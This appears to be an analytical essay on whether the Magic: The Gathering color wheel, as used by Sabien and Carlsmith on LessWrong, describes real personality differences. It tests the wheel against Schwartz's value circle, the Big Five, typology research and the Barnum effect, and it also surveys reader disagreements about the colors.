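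Carlsmith's most basic doubt is about taking guidance from Nature. Some of that guidance would be awful, since some ants raid other colonies and raise the captured young as workers. But he thinks the real problem is that there is no guidance to take, because everything that exists is part of Nature, including styrofoam and chainsaws. You might respect a redwood for surviving so long, but cutting it down would show that it wasn't such a survivor. Keepers need a great deal of yang, or active control, to protect the last two northern white rhinos, both females that can't bear young.

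Carlsmith defends green by replying that deep atheists have a similar problem. They say you can't derive what ought to be from what is, yet they take their own deepest desires as a guide, and those desires are as much a part of Nature as a redwood. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the gap between "is" and "ought" is enough to refute green. But it doesn't show that we owe the redwood anything. Carlsmith also says he has less sympathy for people who ask what Nature as a whole wants.

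### Is green only a feeling?

Every year LessWrong's members review the previous year's posts, and in the winter of 2025–26 they reviewed those from 2024. *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* extended the discussion in mid-January 2026 and asked especially for critical reviews. *Voting results for the 2024 review* reported that Carlsmith came first in the vote and had six posts in the top 50. It also highlighted John Wentworth's review of *On green* as particularly interesting.

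Wentworth, a regular writer on LessWrong, uses *On green* all the time as a name for something he dislikes. His first reaction was that Carlsmith had described it very well and that he wanted nothing to do with it. On rereading, he thought Carlsmith might be describing a feeling linked to the hormone oxytocin. Oxytocin is associated with companionate love, the warmth people feel toward family and close friends, and some people report the same deep connection to all living things or to the universe. Wentworth believes he is probably genetically unable to feel the effects of oxytocin, which would explain why green does not appeal to him.

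Wentworth doubts that green could be useful to someone who doesn't feel it, perhaps by correcting a mistaken distrust of the world. People are fairly good at working out what will serve their goals, he reasons, and it would be strange if they went wrong only where oxytocin acts. More likely, he argues, oxytocin evolved to make people love babies and families for their own sake, and the feeling extended to trees. That would make green a terminal value, something people want for itself. He doesn't object to other people having it, but in an earlier post, *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?*, he complained that many people seem desperate to prove that everyone would share their most precious values.

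The biological part of this is a guess, and one reply counts against it. The commenter feels companionate love so widely that at about age four they had their mother throw frozen peas out of the window so that some might grow into plants, yet they too had read Carlsmith's essay and thought, "Screw Green."

Other replies defended green's usefulness. One commenter argued that green is useful because people have limited foresight and live among other minds. The commenter said people who appreciate green are more likely to respect Chesterton's fences, less likely to cause a disaster by acting alone, and easier for others to trust, but that the case would be much weaker for a single agent in an otherwise mindless universe. Another commenter described learning to swim, when struggling to stay afloat got him a nose full of water and relaxing worked. He also cited China's campaign to eliminate sparrows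 as a disaster that more green might have prevented.

Wentworth's argument doesn't settle these cases, because people can be good at pursuing their goals in general and still do better with a habit of caution, especially where they can't see what they are missing. But someone else in the thread answered that such failures come from a lack of skill, in which case the sparrow campaign needed better ecology. The same commenter said that people who fail with a hopeless method are too quick to declare the task beyond human understanding.

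Both sides of this exchange are arguing about the blue reading of green, which concerns ignorance. Defending green as useful caution doesn't support Carlsmith's further claim that green people notice something even a well-informed person could miss. One commenter said they would hesitate to cut down a rare old tree, but only as they would hesitate to drop a quest item in a video game. They thought Carlsmith had given them no reason to feel anything more.

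## Does the wheel describe real differences between people?

Nobody seems to have published a psychometric test of whether questions about the colors measure anything stable in people. Such a test would need several questions for each color. If the wheel describes real differences, people who agree with one red statement should tend to agree with the others and get similar scores a month later. Someone who scores high on a color should score fairly high on its allies and low on its enemies. The scores should also predict something outside the questionnaire, such as how people react to a fixed schedule.

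The existing evidence is informal. Miami University has a Buzzfeed-style *Magic* colors quiz, made for a project on leadership and games, whose author thinks the five colors fit people rather well. But a quiz can give everyone a color even if the colors don't match anything stable about them. Studies of favorite colors, such as *Exploring the relationships between personality and color preferences*, don't help either, because they measure which hues people like, not which of Magic's philosophies they hold.

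### A ring of values that psychologists have tested

The most similar model that researchers have tested is the circle of basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992. He argued that values form a ring because acting on one helps with some others and gets in the way of the rest. For example, pursuing success fits well with pursuing power, but pursuing power often means neglecting other people's welfare.

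Schwartz's original circle had ten values. In order, they are universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people close to you), tradition and conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which is next to universalism. Someone who holds one value strongly should also hold its neighbors strongly, but not the values on the opposite side.

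Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch (2022) tested a finer version with 19 values in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. They gave 53,472 participants a questionnaire in 32 language versions. It has 57 short descriptions of what matters to a person, three for each value, and participants rate how much each person is like them. If the theory is right, a map that places closely correlated values near each other should show a ring in the predicted order. It mostly did, and the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the great majority of groups.

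A skeptic on LessWrong questioned whether so much symmetry really exists in people, and suspected that somebody had distorted reality to get a clean model. Schwartz's work weakens this objection by showing that a ring of compatible and conflicting values is reasonable to expect. But it doesn't support these five colors in particular, and it conflicts with where the wheel places some of them.

Translating colors into Schwartz's values takes some judgment. Black is close to power and achievement, red to stimulation and hedonism, blue to self-direction (especially independence of thought), and white to conformity, security and benevolence. On that reading, several of Magic's pairs match Schwartz's model. Black and red are neighbors on both rings, and red's love of excitement is opposite white's respect for rules.

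Blue is the main problem because independence of thought lies next to stimulation and across the circle from conformity. That would make blue an ally of red and an enemy of white, but in Magic blue is allied with white and opposed to red. Green doesn't fit in one place. Its respect for established ways belongs with tradition and its love of nature belongs with universalism, with benevolence in between. White is also split, since benevolence is opposite power while security is next to it.

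### Do Sabien's own descriptions fit the ring?

Sabien also describes the colors with the Big Five, the standard traits in personality psychology. They are openness (roughly, appetite for new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency toward negative emotions. In *The MTG Color Wheel (& Humanity)* he rates each color on each trait from ++ down to --. Written as numbers from 2 to −2, his ratings look like this:

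| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Black | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Red | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The ratings are Sabien's impressions, so they can't show what people are like, but they allow a rough check of whether he is consistent. Multiplying two colors' scores on each trait and adding the five products gives a total that is positive if he describes the colors as alike. For white and blue, openness gives −2 × 2 = −4, conscientiousness gives 2 × 1 = 2, neuroticism gives −1 × −1 = 1, and the other two traits give 0, for a total of −1.

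| Allied pair | Total | Enemy pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and blue | −1 | White and black | −7 |
| Blue and black | 0 | Black and green | −6 |
| Black and red | 5 | Green and blue | −2 |
| Red and green | −3 | Blue and red | 2 |
| Green and white | 9 | Red and white | −7 |

Allied pairs average 2 and enemy pairs average −4, so the profiles fit the ring overall. But the allies red and green have opposed profiles, and the enemies blue and red have similar ones. White and blue, also allies, are slightly opposed.

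The totals depend heavily on individual scores, some of which are doubtful. One LessWrong commenter couldn't see why green has such low openness, since accepting things sounds like an open attitude. Sabien's score makes sense if openness means a taste for novelty. Still, if green's openness were 0, the total would rise from −3 to 1 for red and green, and from −2 to 2 for green and blue. Black's low conscientiousness is also doubtful, as Sabien admits. He means that people who fit black don't care much for "shoulds", but a questionnaire would include questions about hard work, and an ambitious person might well say they work hard.

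Even so, Schwartz's circle raises doubts about the same three pairs. It puts blue near red, and it sets white's conformity against blue's independence and green's tradition against red's excitement. The two comparisons aren't independent, because traits and values overlap and both comparisons rely on someone's reading of the colors, but they suggest that a real test should start with these three pairs. The conflict between blue's reason and red's emotion, one of the most familiar on the wheel, may be among its least accurate descriptions of how people differ.

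The profiles also have a gap, since no color scores above 0 on neuroticism or below 0 on extraversion. Anxious or quiet people can still have colors, but their colors wouldn't lead you to expect either trait.

### Readers don't agree on the colors

A classification can only describe something if different people can apply it and get similar answers. On LessWrong, people who applied the color wheel often got different answers, including about which color a dangerous AI would be. One commenter said that the AIs people worry about are white and that the aim is to make them blue. Another had assumed that a dangerous AI is blue, because it is coldly logical, and that people want to make it white, meaning compassionate. The first replied that white's logic is colder than blue's, since a white AI would follow its rules to the letter or push up some number, as Facebook's systems do with clicks, while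 a blue one would try to understand what matters. Carlsmith gave a third answer, that the feared AI is too black and too blue.

They also argued about polyamory, the practice of having several romantic partners with everyone's knowledge. One commenter called it red, "full stop", because it puts what people feel like doing above society's rules. Others said it was blue because people usually come to it through long deliberation, or that it felt green to them because loving several people was their natural state. A former Magic blogger thought it was white because polyamorous communities have a lot of norms.

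One commenter replied that the color depends on what you are classifying. The kind of person who values polyamory is probably red, and so is the idea in the abstract, but polyamory as an institution is white because almost all institutions are. This distinction removes part of the disagreement. It doesn't explain why two people who practice polyamory gave it different colors, but Sabien's rule that motives matter more than acts explains that. Neither point settles the argument about AI, because both commenters were talking about the character of the same machine and disagreed about whether cold logic is white or blue.

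Being more systematic doesn't guarantee a better answer. One commenter classified Burning Man, the arts festival in the Nevada desert, by going through its Ten Principles one by one, adding and subtracting colors. Green got five points, blue three and red two, although another commenter had called the festival red. But the list included only nine of the principles and left out radical self-expression, which is strongly red.

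People also disagree about how to translate another typology into colors. *Mapping of enneagram to MTG personality types*, which two people wrote for fun, gives each of the Enneagram's nine types a pair of colors. It makes the Helper black and green and the Reformer white and red. A commenter eventually settled on white, red and green for the Helper, and thought the Reformer was white and blue.

To measure how serious the problem is, researchers could ask two friends of the same person to name that person's main color independently, and repeat this for a few hundred people. If the friends guessed at random, with each of the five colors equally likely, they would agree a fifth of the time. If their actual agreement were not much better than chance, other questions about the label would not matter.

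### Is nearly everyone white?

One LessWrong commenter argued that the right answer to "What color are you?" is almost always white. In the commenter's view, modern society's virtues and fears are white, and even the great ideological struggles of the twentieth century were between kinds of white. The commenter said the wheel would be useful only if you treated someone who is 70 percent white, with the rest split evenly among the other colors, as the zero point.

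Another reader objected that these examples were all about groups, where you would expect to find white, and that individuals' daily lives look more red and black. The first reader replied that people worry constantly about social pressure and morality, and that shame and guilt show how strong white is in individuals.

In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people in dozens of countries rank his ten values. In most places, people put benevolence, self-direction and universalism at or near the top, conformity and security in the middle, and power at the bottom. So the commenter is right that most people care more about kindness than about power. But much of white is about order, which people don't generally rank first.

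The point about the zero holds whatever the average person's color is. Psychologists usually interpret a personality score by comparing it with other people's scores. Sabien never says whether "white" means that white is your strongest color or that white is stronger in you than in most people. If most people are kind and fairly law-abiding, the first meaning would make most of them white, while the second would give many of them another color.

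### Coloring political ideologies

*MTG colour wheel applied to politics* used GPT-5, an AI model from OpenAI, in November 2025 to list popular political ideologies and assign colors to each. The author thought the results mostly made sense but expected readers to have minor disagreements. This is weak evidence that the colors fit politics, because a model trained on much writing about both Magic and politics could produce plausible matches from the stereotypes alone.

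People disagree about which colors fit a political ideology. Sabien's example of a white dystopia is a fascist regime like that of George Orwell's *1984*. A LessWrong commenter, asked about the Nazis, tentatively chose red and green, for their aggression and their attachment to tradition and nature. A reader on Substack described a fascist rally as white, black and red. Together, these answers use every color but blue. On MetaFilter, one reader asked whether black just meant libertarians, and another thought so because Sabien mentions Ayn Rand. But a libertarian might want freedom for its own sake, which is red, or might have concluded from economics that markets work best, which is blue.

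The post on politics suggests a better way to classify individuals, which is to look at decisions in which they gave up something valuable. A study could at least count such decisions. The post adds that donating to an environmental charity is strong evidence that a person is green, but being green is only weak evidence that a person donates, since most green people may do other things. Inferences between red traits may also differ in strength, so Sabien's claim that one red trait is evidence of others could hold for some traits and not for the rest.

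### Why these five?

Each color pairs a goal with a method, but the goal doesn't require that method. Five goals and five methods make 25 possible pairs. White seeks peace through order, for example, but a LessWrong commenter pointed out that people also seek peace through acceptance, action, knowledge and ruthlessness. The commenter said that only someone who already knew Magic would find it obvious that peace through order was more real than peace through ruthlessness.

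The wheel can describe all 25 combinations of goal and method if one color supplies the goal and another the method. Five are the single colors, and the other 20 are the ten pairs, each taken in both directions. Peace through ruthlessness, for example, combines white goals with black methods, which is how Sabien describes Rorschach. But this makes the objection harder to dismiss. If every combination is possible, "white" is a natural kind of person only if people who want peace are unusually fond of order. That is quite plausible, and a questionnaire could test it, but it doesn't follow from the design of a game.

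The same commenter compared the wheel with the five phases of Chinese philosophy (wood, fire, earth, metal and water) and found it easier to assign a friend a single phase than a single color. The commenter thought that tying goals to methods probably made the colors more memorable but less accurate. One person's experience with friends proves little, but the reasoning is sound, because each condition added to a definition makes it harder for real people to fit.

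It is also unclear why there should be five colors. The commenter asked readers to imagine that the number was wrong, so that either a color was missing or one of the five was fake. The commenter suggested that blue might be the fake because it combines curiosity, which could belong to red or green, with the urge to improve things, which could belong to black or white. Another reader thought red felt the most fake. An experienced player said white was the least essential color in the game, and that during some periods players could speak of Magic as having four colors.

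The player defended five anyway, finding relationships among five things much more interesting than among four. The player also suggested colorless as a possible sixth. Magic uses it for ancient artifacts and alien monsters, and it could stand for things cut off from all human values. These are good reasons for a game designer, but psychologists arrived at the Big Five by having large numbers of people rate themselves and others and looking for ratings that rise and fall together. They still argue about the number. A rival model, HEXACO, has six traits and adds honesty-humility, on which someone typed as black on the color wheel would presumably score low.

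### Types, scales and horoscopes

Personality typologies have a poor record, mostly because people don't come in separate kinds. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, explains that types can be positions on a scale. For example, the game *Dungeons & Dragons* sorts characters into nine moral types, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil", by where they fall on two scales, from good to evil and from lawful to chaotic. The MBTI makes its 16 types in much the same way, by cutting four scales in half. Two people just on either side of a cut get different labels even though their scores on that scale are nearly identical.

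*From multimodal features to behavioural inferences*, a paper on how people interact with robots, uses the Big Five, citing research that found the MBTI unreliable and unrelated to other measures of personality or behavior. That verdict is a little harsh, because the MBTI's four scales do measure parts of four of the Big Five. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa found this when they gave the test to 468 adults for *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* (1989), though they found no sign of distinct types. Similarly, *Categories Versus Dimensions in Personality and Psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reviewed 177 articles that had tested for separate categories in personality and mental disorders, and found that most of the characteristics varied by degree.

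Scales also handle change better than types do, because a score can move slightly while a type label can only stay the same or switch to another. A guest on Clearer Thinking's podcast said that traits keep shifting in adulthood, usually not dramatically, and that treatment can lower a person's neuroticism, not just help them live with it.

This criticism applies less to Sabien, who says that everyone has all five colors to some degree. One LessWrong reader applied this idea by rating themselves 0.8 for white and blue, 0.2 for black and red, and 0 for green. Used this way, the wheel is five scales named after colors, which raises the question of whether they add anything to the scales psychologists already have.

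The descriptions may also seem truer than they are. In the **Barnum effect**, people accept a vague description as an accurate account of themselves in particular. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a personality test and later gave each what was supposed to be an individual result. They all received the same text, taken mostly from an astrology book, and rated its accuracy 4.26 out of 5 on average.

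Readers on LessWrong brought up horoscopes too. One answered that an easy way to rule out Forer's effect is to see whether people ever say "I'm definitely not an X." Several readers did reject a color outright, and everyone might agree that Captain Picard of *Star Trek* isn't red. This is a fair reply, since a Barnum description fits everybody. But Picard is fictional, so agreement about him shows only that people understand the stereotypes. People may also reject a color because they dislike it. One reader started out as white and green, felt bad about white's oppressiveness, then cheered up on seeing that Professor McGonagall from *Harry Potter* was white. The reader noticed that they were choosing a color they could feel good about instead of describing themselves.

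Forer's method would be a good way to test the wheel. Researchers would give people a description of a color they didn't choose, tell them it is their result, and count how many accept it. Sabien's accounts of what goes wrong with each color would probably do better on this test than his lists of associated words, which for blue include both "creativity" and "patience". He calls his own sketches of three-color people "horoscope-y".

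### What would count as a mistake?

One LessWrong reader who knew the game well asked how anyone decides which parts of it describe people. For instance, white and blue have many flying creatures and green has few, and the reader asked whether that is only a rule of the game or a symbol of something like openness to experience. The reader also asked whether such an interpretation could be wrong, and how anyone would notice. Someone in the thread guessed why the themes appeal to people, but no one proposed a way to test the interpretations.

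Sabien answers such doubts by saying that he treats his labels as "clear-opinions-lightly-held", which he is ready to drop. That is a sensible way to use a rough tool, and it means that no single guess can prove or refute his case. If a supposedly red person turns out to love schedules, Sabien can say that they have more white in them than he thought, and he may be right.

Sabien's answer is so flexible that what remains is a claim about the wheel's users, that they guess better about people with the colors than without them. He could test this by writing down his predictions before he knows the outcomes and comparing their accuracy with that of guesses by someone who knows the same people but has never heard of the wheel.
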